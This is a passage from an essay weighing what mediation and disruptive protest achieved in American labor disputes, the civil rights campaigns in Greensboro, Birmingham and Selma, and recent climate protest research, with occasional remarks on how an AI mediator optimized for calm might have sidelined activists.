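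The same act created the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, an independent agency that took over work from the Department of Labor. James Dewey, one of the department's conciliators, had assisted Murphy in the Flint talks. The service's mediators help the parties bargain during the 80 days and in ordinary disputes. Their legal task is to prevent or minimize interruptions to commerce, which is close to the goal of a calm-optimizing system. However, they cannot impose terms, so workers are legally free to reject their proposals.

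The two acts differ mainly in scope. The railway act delays nearly every strike over a new contract in two industries, whereas presidents had invoked Taft-Hartley's emergency powers only 37 times by October 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

### Settlements or postponements?

Time's *Taft-Hartley* (1959) credited the emergency procedure with "better than fair success". Whether it succeeded depends on whether success means a fair settlement or just continued production. Rehmus's *The Operation of the National Emergency Provisions* more cautiously described the procedure's devices as ways of stopping strikes "or at least delaying" them.

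Delaying a strike can achieve little, as two West Coast dock disputes show. A court stopped the dockworkers' strike in June 1948, and when the government held a vote on the employers' final offer, none of the dockworkers voted. They walked out in September and stayed out for 95 days. In 1971 a court halted another strike after 100 days, but the workers resumed it the following January.

LeRoy and Johnson, in *Death by Lethal Injunction* (2001), argue that the injunctions did lasting harm. They examined the 32 disputes in which presidents had sought an injunction and found that strong unions in steel, shipping and the docks nearly always lost their strikes and then lost ground in bargaining. They also blame the procedure for turning public opinion against strikers. Delay can also hurt a union more directly by giving the employer time to build up stock.

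LeRoy and Johnson's verdict seems too sweeping for the steel strike of 1959, in which the union won a raise and kept the work rules that the companies had wanted to weaken. They also link the national decline in strikes to President Jimmy Carter's injunction against coal miners in 1978, but the miners largely ignored that order. Large strikes fell from 298 in 1977 to 219 in 1978, then rose to 235 the next year. Since presidents intervened only in exceptional disputes, it is hard to know how the same strikes would have ended without intervention.

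Canada allows a larger comparison because its provinces adopted different rules at different times. Peter Cramton, Morley Gunderson and Joseph Tracy studied private-sector contract negotiations there between 1967 and 1993. They found that compulsory conciliation, in which the parties must meet a government mediator before a strike, did little to reduce the cost of strikes. Banning replacement workers raised wages but also made strikes longer and more frequent. Their results suggest that leverage did more than government mediation to change what workers got.

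### When mediation helped workers

Mediation helped workers when they could keep up the pressure during talks and the mediator could make the employer take part. Both conditions held in Flint, but neither held for long in the 1937 strike against several smaller steel companies, known as Little Steel. Those strikers picketed outside the mills. Chicago police killed ten demonstrators on Memorial Day, and the companies refused a federal mediation board's request to sign an agreement. Ohio's governor, Martin Davey, first used the National Guard to keep closed mills closed while the board tried to mediate. When the talks failed, he had the Guard protect workers who wanted to return, and the strike collapsed. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) reports that nobody on the companies' side faced prosecution for the deaths. Fired workers waited five years for back pay averaging a couple hundred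 dollars.

Workers lost leverage when mediation used up time and the government then took away the option to strike. In 2022 American railroad workers went through mediation, an emergency board and cooling-off periods. The board recommended raises of 24 percent over five years but offered little on paid sick leave, and members of four of the twelve unions rejected the resulting deal. Congress imposed it on all twelve before any could strike. A separate proposal for seven days of paid sick leave won 52 votes in the Senate but needed 60. The White House encouraged talks with individual railroads, and through them many of the workers got some sick days the following year.

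## What did disruption and mediation each achieve in the civil rights campaigns?

Until 1964 the federal government had a mediation service for labor disputes but none for racial ones. When Black students began holding sit-ins in 1960, local officials had to calm the conflicts themselves. Officials in Greensboro, North Carolina, prided themselves on handling race relations politely.

### Greensboro's civility

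On February 1, 1960, four students from North Carolina A&T, a Black college, sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of the Woolworth's in Greensboro and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. Hundreds of students joined them that week. After a bomb threat closed the store on Saturday, the students agreed to stop while a mayor's committee looked for a solution. The truce lasted almost two months, and the store managers rejected the committee's compromise. The students resumed the sit-ins on April 1 and backed them with a boycott. Woolworth's opened the counter to Black customers in July.

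The historian William Chafe argues in *Civilities and Civil Rights* (1980) that good manners delayed desegregation in Greensboro, North Carolina. The day after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the city's school board voted to comply. But it admitted only six Black students to white schools in 1957 and few others for years afterwards, and the schools did not fully desegregate until 1971. In Chafe's account, white leaders treated open conflict as bad manners, so a Black resident who pressed a complaint seemed to be the one causing trouble. They also mistook Black residents' silence for contentment. Token admissions helped the state persuade judges that it was obeying the law.

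Chafe shows that politeness let white leaders feel progressive while changing little. It is harder to show that politeness delayed desegregation, because openly hostile cities moved no faster. Birmingham admitted its first Black students to white schools six years after Greensboro did, and many Southern districts did not fully desegregate until around 1970, when the courts stopped accepting delay from any of them. Civility also protected the Greensboro students, who could sit at the lunch counter for days without the beatings that protesters suffered elsewhere.

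Lunch counters are a better test because hundreds of Southern cities had them. Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews compared these cities in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (2015) and found that a sit-in campaign made a city's counters much more likely to desegregate.

### Birmingham before the cameras

Students and Black business leaders in Birmingham negotiated with the city's merchants early in 1962, got nowhere, and began a boycott called the Selective Buying Campaign (Alabama News Center, 2023). The merchants made their September promise under the threat of larger demonstrations and broke it once the threat had passed.

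King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) chose its targets in Birmingham with its failure in Albany in mind. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963*, King's aide Wyatt Tee Walker planned sit-ins and pickets at downtown stores so that the merchants would press the city commission to repeal its segregation laws. City politicians could ignore Black residents, few of whom could vote, but the stores needed Black customers, especially before Easter. The organizers also demanded that the city adopt a merit system for city jobs and reopen parks it had closed, this time without segregation. Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign* notes that the press largely ignored these demands and blamed "outside agitators."

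Historians disagree about whether the organizers planned from the start to provoke Connor, the police commissioner. Encyclopedia of Alabama says they did not, because the Kennedy administration had given them no reason to expect federal help. But the reference publisher EBSCO says King saw the campaign as a possible way to force federal intervention. The campaign's quiet opening suggests the organizers began with an economic plan and turned to confrontation when that plan stalled.

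The sit-ins began on April 3, and Connor's officers arrested the protesters politely. Most Black residents stayed away, and some established Black leaders negotiated with white officials without Shuttlesworth's knowledge. National reporters found little to cover. Then Connor sent police dogs to disperse a crowd of Black bystanders, and journalists recorded a dog attacking a man. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama, this episode persuaded King and Walker to seek confrontations that would draw coverage. Even so, by the end of April the campaign was close to defeat.

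### The children's marches and the settlement

On May 2, SCLC organizers sent schoolchildren out to march. Connor at first avoided force and took hundreds of them to jail in school buses. The next day, with the jails full, he turned to fire hoses and dogs. The children stayed nonviolent, but angry Black spectators threw bricks and bottles at the police.

That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy warned that denying Black residents equal rights made "increasing turmoil inevitable," according to Real Time 1960s' *RFK Speaks Out on Birmingham*. But he also questioned the timing of the marches, because the city had just elected a new government, and said that a child's death would be unacceptable. He wanted the two sides to settle the matter in meetings, "not in the streets." His concern for the children was reasonable, but his argument about timing repeated the advice the clergymen had given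 three weeks earlier.

A May 6 editorial in The Harvard Crimson argued that King's followers would probably reject a cooling-off period, since they had begun the campaign because they were tired of waiting. The administration had also offered them little in exchange for a pause. President Kennedy said the federal government had done all it legally could. Erwin Griswold, a member of the U.S. Civil Rights Commission, replied that Kennedy "hasn't even started to use the powers that are available to him," according to Time's *Races*.

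Federal officials had bargained for calm before. In 1961 the Freedom Riders, Black and white passengers who rode together on interstate buses through the South, met mobs that beat them and burned one of their buses. Kent Germany's *Inside the Kennedy White House, 1963* describes the deal that got them out of Alabama. Mississippi would protect the riders long enough to arrest them, and in return could expect little federal pressure to desegregate. The riders went to jail, but more kept coming, and that fall federal regulators ordered bus companies to end segregation in their terminals.

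Photographs from Birmingham led President Kennedy to send Burke Marshall, the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, to arrange talks. Marshall got white business leaders to negotiate, which the protesters had not managed alone. But he first persuaded King to accept a truce that would have ended the protests without any real concessions from the white side, repeating the mistake of September 1962. Shuttlesworth, who had needed hospital treatment after the police turned a hose on him, refused to stop without concrete results. His refusal led the negotiators to reconsider the terms, and on May 10 they announced the agreement on lunch counters and jobs.

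If Marshall had used an AI mediator to draft that first truce, it could have recorded agreement from the city's business leaders and from King, the most famous man in the movement. Shuttlesworth would have looked like the obstacle, even though he had spent seven years organizing in Birmingham, had survived the bombing of his house, and had already suspended protests once in exchange for the merchants' promises.

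The settlement was modest, since it left schools and parks segregated, and it was fragile. The next night bombs damaged the home of King's brother and the motel where King often stayed, and several hours of rioting followed. On a White House recording from May 12, Marshall worries that Black residents would become "uncontrollable" if the agreement failed. Kennedy moved troops to nearby bases, but the agreement held and he did not send them in.

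### From Birmingham to the Civil Rights Act

Kennedy's civil rights proposals became much stronger after Birmingham. In February he had announced fairly weak measures on voting, schools and discrimination in areas under federal control. By May 20 he and his advisers had agreed that a new bill had to outlaw segregation in public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants, and he announced the bill on June 11. Kent Germany attributes the change to the Birmingham protests and the attention they drew at home and abroad.

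The bill was meant partly to calm the streets. Robert Kennedy said the administration wanted to "get them into the courts and out of the streets." The clergymen also preferred this, but the bill would give Black Southerners new rights to enforce in court. Congress had applied the same logic to strikes in the National Labor Relations Act.

Birmingham was one of several causes of the law. The Justice Department counted 758 demonstrations in 186 cities in the ten weeks after the settlement. Encyclopedia of Alabama also lists international pressure and urban riots among the reasons Kennedy acted, so the fear of violence probably helped too. Congress then strengthened the bill by adding a commission on equal employment and a ban on job discrimination against women. In Birmingham, Klansmen killed four girls by bombing a church in September 1963, and the city fully desegregated only after the act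 passed.

### Selma and the Community Relations Service

The Civil Rights Act also created the Community Relations Service, a federal agency to help communities settle disputes over discrimination. Its staff had to mediate in confidence and could not help prosecute a case they had mediated. Like federal labor mediators, they could not impose terms. The agency's first director was LeRoy Collins, a former governor of Florida who had said on television in 1960 that it was morally wrong for stores to refuse Black customers at lunch counters.

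Collins's hardest case was Selma, Alabama, where only about 2 percent of eligible Black residents could vote. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a younger and more militant organization than King's SCLC, had been registering voters there since 1963. The SCLC joined in January 1965. The city's public safety director, Wilson Baker, wanted to keep arrests calm, as Pritchett had in Albany. But Sheriff Jim Clark controlled the courthouse where people had to register, and he shoved and clubbed applicants. In February King wrote from the Selma jail that there were more Black people in the jail than on the voting rolls.

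On February 18, a state trooper shot Jimmie Lee Jackson, a young Black church deacon, during a protest in nearby Marion. Jackson died eight days later. Organizers planned a march to the state capitol in Montgomery, 54 miles away. On March 7, about 600 people crossed the Edmund Pettus Bridge out of Selma, and state troopers and Clark's men attacked them with clubs and tear gas. ABC interrupted a film about the Nuremberg trials to show the footage.

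King called on clergy from around the country to join another march on March 9. His lawyers asked a federal judge, Frank Johnson, to stop the state from interfering. Johnson instead forbade the march until he could hold a hearing. King had defied a state court's order in Birmingham, but federal courts were among the movement's most useful allies. If he marched, he risked losing Johnson's support, and if he canceled, he risked losing the hundreds of people who had just arrived.

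President Johnson sent Collins to Selma. Collins first asked King to call off the march, but King refused. Collins then proposed that the marchers cross the bridge, stop in front of the troopers, pray and turn back. He took the idea to Clark and to Al Lingo, the head of the state troopers, and both agreed not to attack if the marchers did this. King said he would try but could not promise that everyone would follow him.

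About 2,000 people marched, most of them unaware of the arrangement. They knelt and prayed on the far side of the bridge. The troopers then cleared the road to Montgomery, perhaps to tempt King into breaking the court order, but he turned the march around.

Collins probably prevented another mass beating, this time of a much larger crowd. He also helped King avoid open conflict with the judge. On March 17 Judge Johnson approved a full march to Montgomery, reasoning that the right to protest should match the size of the wrong. Collins's compromise kept the campaign's options open because the hearing was only days away and the marchers stayed in town. It resembled the 1937 Chrysler evacuation, when strikers left the plants but state troops kept the machines idle.

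The agreement damaged trust within the movement. SNCC members felt that King had deceived them, and many moved their protests to Montgomery. Secrecy let Collins talk to both sides, but it also kept marchers from deciding for themselves whether to accept the bargain. That evening white men in Selma beat three visiting ministers, and one of them, James Reeb, died two days later. Blaming Collins for that attack would be unfair, but his agreement covered only the bridge.

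The march to Montgomery began on March 21, protected by soldiers and federalized National Guard troops. About 25,000 people reached the capitol four days later. That night, Klansmen murdered Viola Liuzzo, a white volunteer from Detroit. When Collins ran for the Senate in Florida in 1968, opponents attacked him with a photograph of him walking with King, and he lost.

On March 15 President Johnson asked Congress for a strong voting rights law, and he signed it on August 6. Before the Selma campaign began, he had already told the Justice Department to start drafting such a law, so the marches probably brought it sooner and made it harder to weaken, rather than giving him the idea. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from about 7 percent of eligible residents to about 60 percent by 1967.

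Collins mediated two days after the attack, which had already outraged the country. If he had arranged the same retreat on March 7, he would have spared 600 people the clubs and tear gas, but there would have been no footage of the attack. It would have been wrong for a mediator to let the beating happen for the sake of the footage. But an AI mediator that arranged a quiet retreat at every confrontation would have removed much of the pressure on Congress, unless it also got Black residents registered to vote.

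### How unpopular were the protests?

Most Americans thought the protesters were hurting their own cause. Gallup asked national samples about them several times. The wording here is slightly shortened:

| Date | Question | Favorable answer | Unfavorable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | Will sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations help or hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South? | 28% | 57% |
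| Mid-1961 | Do you approve or disapprove of what the Freedom Riders are doing? | 22% | 61% |
| August 1963 | Do you feel favorable or unfavorable toward the planned civil rights rally in Washington? | 23% | 60% |
| May 1964 | Are mass demonstrations more likely to help or hurt the cause of racial equality? | 16% | 74% |

Gallup put the August 1963 question only to people who had heard of the planned rally, the March on Washington, where a quarter of a million people gathered peacefully and King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech. The help-or-hurt questions measure predictions rather than sympathy, because a supporter could still expect a sit-in to backfire. The samples were mostly white, so the results are weak evidence of what Black Americans thought.

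Support for a law giving everyone the right to service in hotels, restaurants and similar places rose while opinion of the demonstrations worsened. In June 1963, 49 percent of Americans favored such a law and 42 percent opposed it. By early 1964, 61 percent favored it and 31 percent opposed it. The polls can't show that protest caused the rise, since Kennedy's assassination and Johnson's support for the bill came in between. But they do show that support for a campaign's goal can grow even as its methods become less popular. An AI assistant that advised organizers to follow polls about the demonstrations would have told them to cancel the March on Washington.

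The Selma campaign was more popular. In a Harris poll that spring, 48 percent of Americans sided with the civil rights groups and 21 percent with the state of Alabama. The question described a conflict between two sides, and television had just shown Alabama state troopers beating marchers.

### Wasow on headlines and votes

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), political scientist Omar Wasow tested whether the tactics of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 changed news coverage and elections. He combined records of protests with nearly 275,000 front-page headlines, the *Congressional Record*, opinion polls and county election results.

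He found that nonviolent protests predicted front-page headlines about civil rights the next day and more talk of civil rights in Congress. Protests in which protesters used violence predicted headlines about riots. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, after Birmingham. Concern about crime and disorder peaked at about 41 percent in August 1967, after that summer's riots.

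Police violence drew more attention to a protest but had less effect on how reporters described it. Newspapers wrote mainly about rights when the police attacked nonviolent protesters, but wrote about disorder when protesters were violent and the police restrained. In Albany in July 1962, after some people in a crowd threw bricks and bottles at Pritchett's officers, the *New York Times* described "2,000 angry Negroes" on its front page. According to Inkstick's *The Power of Protest Part I*, a protest with violence on both sides received almost three times as much *Times* coverage as one without violence.

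Nonviolent protesters therefore faced a cruel tradeoff, because police attacks increased coverage and sympathy but people got hurt. When the police stayed calm, reporters often lost interest, which helps explain why Pritchett's restraint had worked so well in Albany.

For the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, Wasow counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. For one dataset on violent protests, he used a threshold of ten arrests instead. He compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between counties. He also matched exposed counties with similar unexposed ones, and ran separate tests on counties that were at least 90 percent white, where the county result approximates the white vote.

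In Wasow's models, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests, and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points in the corresponding models for counties near violent protests. Wasow treats the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for Black interests, which is reasonable for those years but imperfect, since the Vietnam War also divided Democrats. He also acknowledges that there is no sharp distinction between nonviolent and violent protests.

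### Rain as a natural experiment

Counties near riots may have differed from others in ways that also changed their votes. To separate the effect of riots from those differences, Wasow used rainfall in the week after King was assassinated on April 4, 1968, when most of that month's 137 violent protests took place. Rain keeps people indoors, and where it falls doesn't depend on politics. If rain made riots less likely in some places, it divided counties almost at random. Researchers call a variable used this way an instrument.

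The estimate is a ratio:

effect of violent protest = (difference in vote between wet and dry counties) ÷ (difference in exposure to violent protest)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wet counties were 20 percentage points less likely than dry ones to be near a riot and voted 1.2 points more Democratic in November. The estimated effect of a riot would be 1.2 ÷ 0.20, or a loss of 6 points for the Democrats.

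Wasow's rainfall estimates for mostly white counties were 5.6 and 7.9 points, while ordinary comparisons gave 1.6 to 1.8, so his summary gives a shift of 1.5 to 7.9 percent among whites toward the Republicans. As a check, he tried rain from just before the assassination and from later in April, when there were few riots. Neither predicted the November vote. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Racial Protest, Violence, and Backlash* (2020), he said a skeptic would need a better explanation of why rain in the week after the assassination did predict it.

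The method works only if rain in that week affected the November vote solely through violent protest. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 ways in which using weather as an instrument might violate this assumption. If other studies have shown that rain changes many kinds of behavior, any of those changes might also affect the outcome.

In April 1968, rain could also have kept people away from peaceful memorial marches. Wasow's main source on nonviolent protest recorded too few events of any kind that month to rule this out. The division also magnifies small errors. In the invented example, if 0.4 of the 1.2 points came from something other than riots, the true effect would be 4 points rather than 6.

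Another problem is that neighboring counties share their weather. A few storms can soak a whole region, so hundreds of wet counties may amount to only a handful of independent observations. In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) found that standard tests could report a nonexistent effect in up to 99 percent of cases when both rain and the outcome followed regional patterns. The paper proposed checking what effect rain on irrelevant days appeared to have. Wasow's checks with other weeks in April follow the same idea, but they cover only two periods. Rain from the same week in many other years would better show how often chance produces such a result.

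Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of Wasow's rainfall estimates. The direction of his finding is more certain than its size, because the ordinary comparisons and the headlines, which don't rely on rainfall, also support that direction.

Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots, adding about 2 points to the Democrats' vote share in affected counties. Hubert Humphrey, who lost narrowly to Richard Nixon, won about 75 percent of the simulations. That figure assumes that the estimated effect is right and that Humphrey's gains came from Nixon. In this scenario King is also still alive in November, which could have changed the election in ways that no model of riots would capture. The riots were a response to King's murder, not a tactic that anyone in the movement had chosen.

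The riots may also have brought some benefits. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act a week after King's death. Wasow told the Niskanen Center that the violence may well have added urgency, but he could not separate its effect from that of sympathy for King, and the same law included new penalties for rioting. He pointed out that the larger victories of 1964 and 1965 had followed mainly nonviolent protest.

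### Did the protests change white attitudes for good?

In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, Mazumder (2018) compared counties where the *New York Times* had reported civil rights protests between 1960 and 1965 with counties where it had not. In surveys from 2006 to 2011, white residents of the protest counties were more likely to be Democrats, expressed less racial resentment, and were about 2 percentage points more likely to support affirmative action.

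Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites’ racial attitudes?*, found a likely reason for much of this difference. College students led many of the protests, and college towns tend to have more liberal residents with or without protests. Once they accounted for college education and some other county characteristics, the effect of protest fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant in eight of nine tests. In the ninth, racial resentment was still lower in counties with more reported protests.

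The newspaper data were also incomplete. Of 64 Southern counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960, the *Times* reported no civil rights protest in 20. This also affects Wasow's results, because he relied on the *Times* for nonviolent protests, although his 100-mile radius makes a missed event less important.

Biggs and colleagues still think the movement had a powerful influence on white Americans. They mainly object to looking for that influence close to the protests. The organizers in Birmingham and Selma wanted to persuade people hundreds of miles away to press Washington to act. If a television viewer in Ohio and one in Oregon both changed their minds about segregation after watching the attack in Selma, comparing their counties would show no effect.

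## Does disruption usually help, or do we remember only the campaigns that won?

Abolition, women's suffrage, labor rights and Black civil rights are famous partly because they succeeded. All four used disruption, but that doesn't show that disruption works, because campaigns that failed may have used it just as often. Suppose 200 campaigns use disruption and 20 win, while 50 don't and 5 win. A historian who studied only the 25 winners would find that 80 percent had used disruption, even though both kinds of campaign succeeded 10 percent of the time.

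Ozden and Glover conclude in *Protest movements* that most protest movements have little success, while a small percentage achieve a great deal. William Gamson partly avoided the selection problem by including unsuccessful groups in his American sample. Few people remember King's less successful campaigns in Albany and Chicago as well as they remember Birmingham.

### Disruption for unjust and failed causes

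Mob attacks on American abolitionists in the 1830s succeeded in Charleston, where officials and most white residents agreed with the mobs, but backfired in the North, where many people who disliked abolitionists still valued free speech.

White Southerners also used disruption to keep schools segregated. In 1956 Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia called for "massive resistance" to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling. In September 1958 Virginia's governor closed schools in three districts to avoid admitting Black students, which locked out nearly 13,000 children. After courts rejected that policy, Prince Edward County shut its public school system for five years. In New Orleans in 1960, white parents boycotted two elementary schools that had admitted four Black girls, while crowds outside screamed at the children. Officials did much of the disrupting, but the parents' boycott was the same tactic King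 used in Montgomery. Ten years after the 1954 ruling, only about 2 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Massive resistance eventually lost, but it helped delay desegregation for years, and an AI system optimized for calm would have done good if it had weakened that resistance.

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, was a moral reform that succeeded but was later reversed. In the winter of 1873–74, women in Ohio and other states marched into saloons and prayed and sang until the owners agreed to close. Most of the saloons soon reopened. Starting in 1900, Carrie Nation smashed bars in Kansas with rocks and a hatchet. The Anti-Saloon League, which used lawful election pressure, probably did more than these protests to win the Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919. The country repealed it in 1933. Many temperance campaigners had also worked against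 slavery or for women's votes, and they were just as sure they were right about alcohol. An observer in 1919 could not have predicted from the campaigners' tactics or confidence which of these reforms would last.

### Why studies of protest seem to disagree

Some researchers report that peaceful protest works best, and others report that disruption or even violence does. In *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues argue that many of these studies answer different questions. They propose that anyone who calls a protest effective should specify the type of action, the audience and the outcome.

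Protest actions differ in whether they break a society's norms for expressing disagreement and whether they directly harm people or property. A march or petition does neither. A sit-in, a strike or a blocked road breaks norms without that kind of harm. Riots and property destruction count as violent. The audience may already sympathize with the cause or resist it. The outcome may be mobilization, meaning that people back or join the protesters, or policy change.

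In the studies reviewed, peaceful and conventional protest was best at mobilizing sympathizers, because they identify more easily with peaceful protesters and risk less by joining them. Disruptive protest was better at moving resistant people toward a change in policy. They don't want the protest to succeed and can ignore a march, but they may accept a concession to end a disruption. A sit-in can therefore desegregate a lunch counter without attracting any new supporters.

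This explains much of the disagreement, although the pattern is tentative. Shuman and colleagues wrote a narrative review without a pooled estimate of the effects. Their "policy change" category combines laws that passed with answers to survey questions about policy. Few of the studies measured both mobilization and policy, and most of the research comes from Western democracies. In *Do Protests Work?* (2025), a critical review of the field, Michael Dickens also criticizes Shuman and colleagues for making many claims with little support.

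### The activist's dilemma

Tactics that draw attention to a movement can also reduce sympathy for it, a problem the psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff named the activist's dilemma. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an early report of experiments on this problem, describes three tests involving animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics reduced support because people identified less with the movement. "Extreme" covered inflammatory rhetoric, blocked traffic and damaged property, so the general finding does not isolate the effect of harsh language.

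The British climate group Just Stop Oil shows how much attention disruption can attract. Its members demanded an end to new oil and gas licenses, and between 2022 and 2025 they blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, counted its mentions in British newspapers. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, another climate group, held a march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil's small disruptions that month got more coverage. In July 2023, climate change appeared in 427 sports articles, compared with a monthly average of 157 from 2021 to 2024.

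The coverage was rarely about oil licenses. The newspaper database most often filed articles about the group under "Civil Unrest", followed by crime and legal action. The insult "eco-zealots" appeared in 1,353 articles that mentioned the group, more than half of them in the *Daily Mail*.

Protesters can lose public sympathy without losing support for their demands. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed each of 1,698 people in Germany one of three invented news reports. In the first, climate activists demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry. In the second, they blocked the street next to it, and in the third, a driver attacked them during the blockade. On a scale from 1 to 11, readers rated the activists' actions 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for the demands was about the same in all three groups.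 An American experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that civil disobedience by climate protesters reduced support for them but did not change support for a halt to new oil and gas drilling.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports the largest of these experiments, and its results point the other way. A representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who read about extreme actions were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. The drop was larger for more extreme actions. On policy, this result deserves more weight than the German one, because Joly and colleagues recruited left-leaning volunteers online, many of whom already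 had firm views of road blockades. Even in the German group that read about the park, 23 percent later said the activists had blocked the street.

### The radical flank effect

Protesters who make themselves unpopular may still help others in their movement. The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on how its moderates fare. It is positive if moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

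The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea from the civil rights movement. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organizations such as the NAACP as more radical ones, including King's SCLC, became active. But donations might have risen because civil rights was in the news. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that the causation can run the other way, since a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning.

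Simpson and colleagues tested whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one in two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical demands and whether it used radical tactics, such as throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees. The description of the moderate group never changed, so any difference in its support had to come from the first group. Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, but radical demands did not.

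In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) used invented news stories about two groups, in Britain and in the United States. They compared support for a peaceful group when its partner was violent and when its partner was also peaceful, then made the same comparison for a violent group. The French and German experiments also measured whether extreme tactics affected other climate groups.

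| Experiment | Support for the radicals | Support for the moderates | Support for the policy or wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 | No change found |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Fell | Rose from 69.3 to 73.2 | No decline found |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | No significant change | Rose from 3.36 to 4.12 | Not tested |
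| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Fell from 2.70 to 1.91 | No significant change overall | Not tested |
| French experiment | Fell | No rise found | Fell |
| Joly and colleagues, Germany | Rating of their actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 | No significant change | No significant change |

The scales differ, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Flank effects are therefore of little help to a movement without a moderate group that can gain support.

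The gain for moderates is probably small where it exists. In both of Simpson and colleagues' experiments it was about 0.14 standard deviations, so the two groups' answers overlapped almost completely. Their design also favored a positive result, because participants read about the moderates right after the radicals, when the contrast was fresh. Dasch and colleagues' British study found a much larger gain of 0.5 standard deviations, but Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated it with 127 Americans and found almost none (0.03). Kane's result is good evidence against an effect as large as the original, but a sample that small could easily miss one the size that Simpson and colleagues found. The French study found no gain either, and it was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small one, so its result is stronger evidence.

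Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on flank effects in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found that radical groups can either strengthen or weaken moderates, that violence makes harm to the moderates more likely, and that radicals seldom leave support for moderates unchanged. The last finding is hard to reconcile with the French, German and replication results. Journals' preference for striking findings may partly explain the discrepancy.

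Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied the question outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*. They used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments for their attitude to Fridays for Future, which organizes authorized marches. When an outlet had reported more over the previous month on Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, its articles were more favorable to the marchers than coverage of the marchers alone would predict. Reader comments were also more favorable at left-leaning outlets, but less favorable at right-leaning ones. The benefit to the marchers disappeared over longer periods.

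The evidence on actual policy change is thinner, and it conflicts. Shuman and colleagues cite a comparison of many movements that found those with a violent flank reached their goals more often than wholly nonviolent ones. Dasch and colleagues cite another comparison, by Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, that found violent flanks had no significant effect.

### The motorway blockade of 2022

From November 7 to 11, 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, a protest research group, knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,741 people on November 4 and question 1,415 of them again after the protests.

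The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and the share who supported its goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, presents the rise to 53.7 percent as evidence of a radical flank effect in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), but the figure doesn't establish one. The United Nations climate conference COP27 opened the day before the blockade, and Social Change Lab accepts that news of the conference could have caused the overall rise.

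Its better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more between the surveys also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more. For each extra point of awareness, support rose by an estimated 0.09 points, a link that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92. If the estimate uses the surveys' own scales, the blockade would account for about 0.02 points of extra support, roughly a third of the average rise in support.

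People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate conference, and the conference might have changed their views. Social Change Lab replies that, if so, people who were more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have been more supportive of climate policies. It found no significant link, and the estimate was slightly negative. The reply is reasonable but not decisive, because climate news could improve the image of a familiar charity without changing opinions of particular policies. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have made them seem more different.

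*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) claims only that the protests and the increased support were linked, which the data can support.

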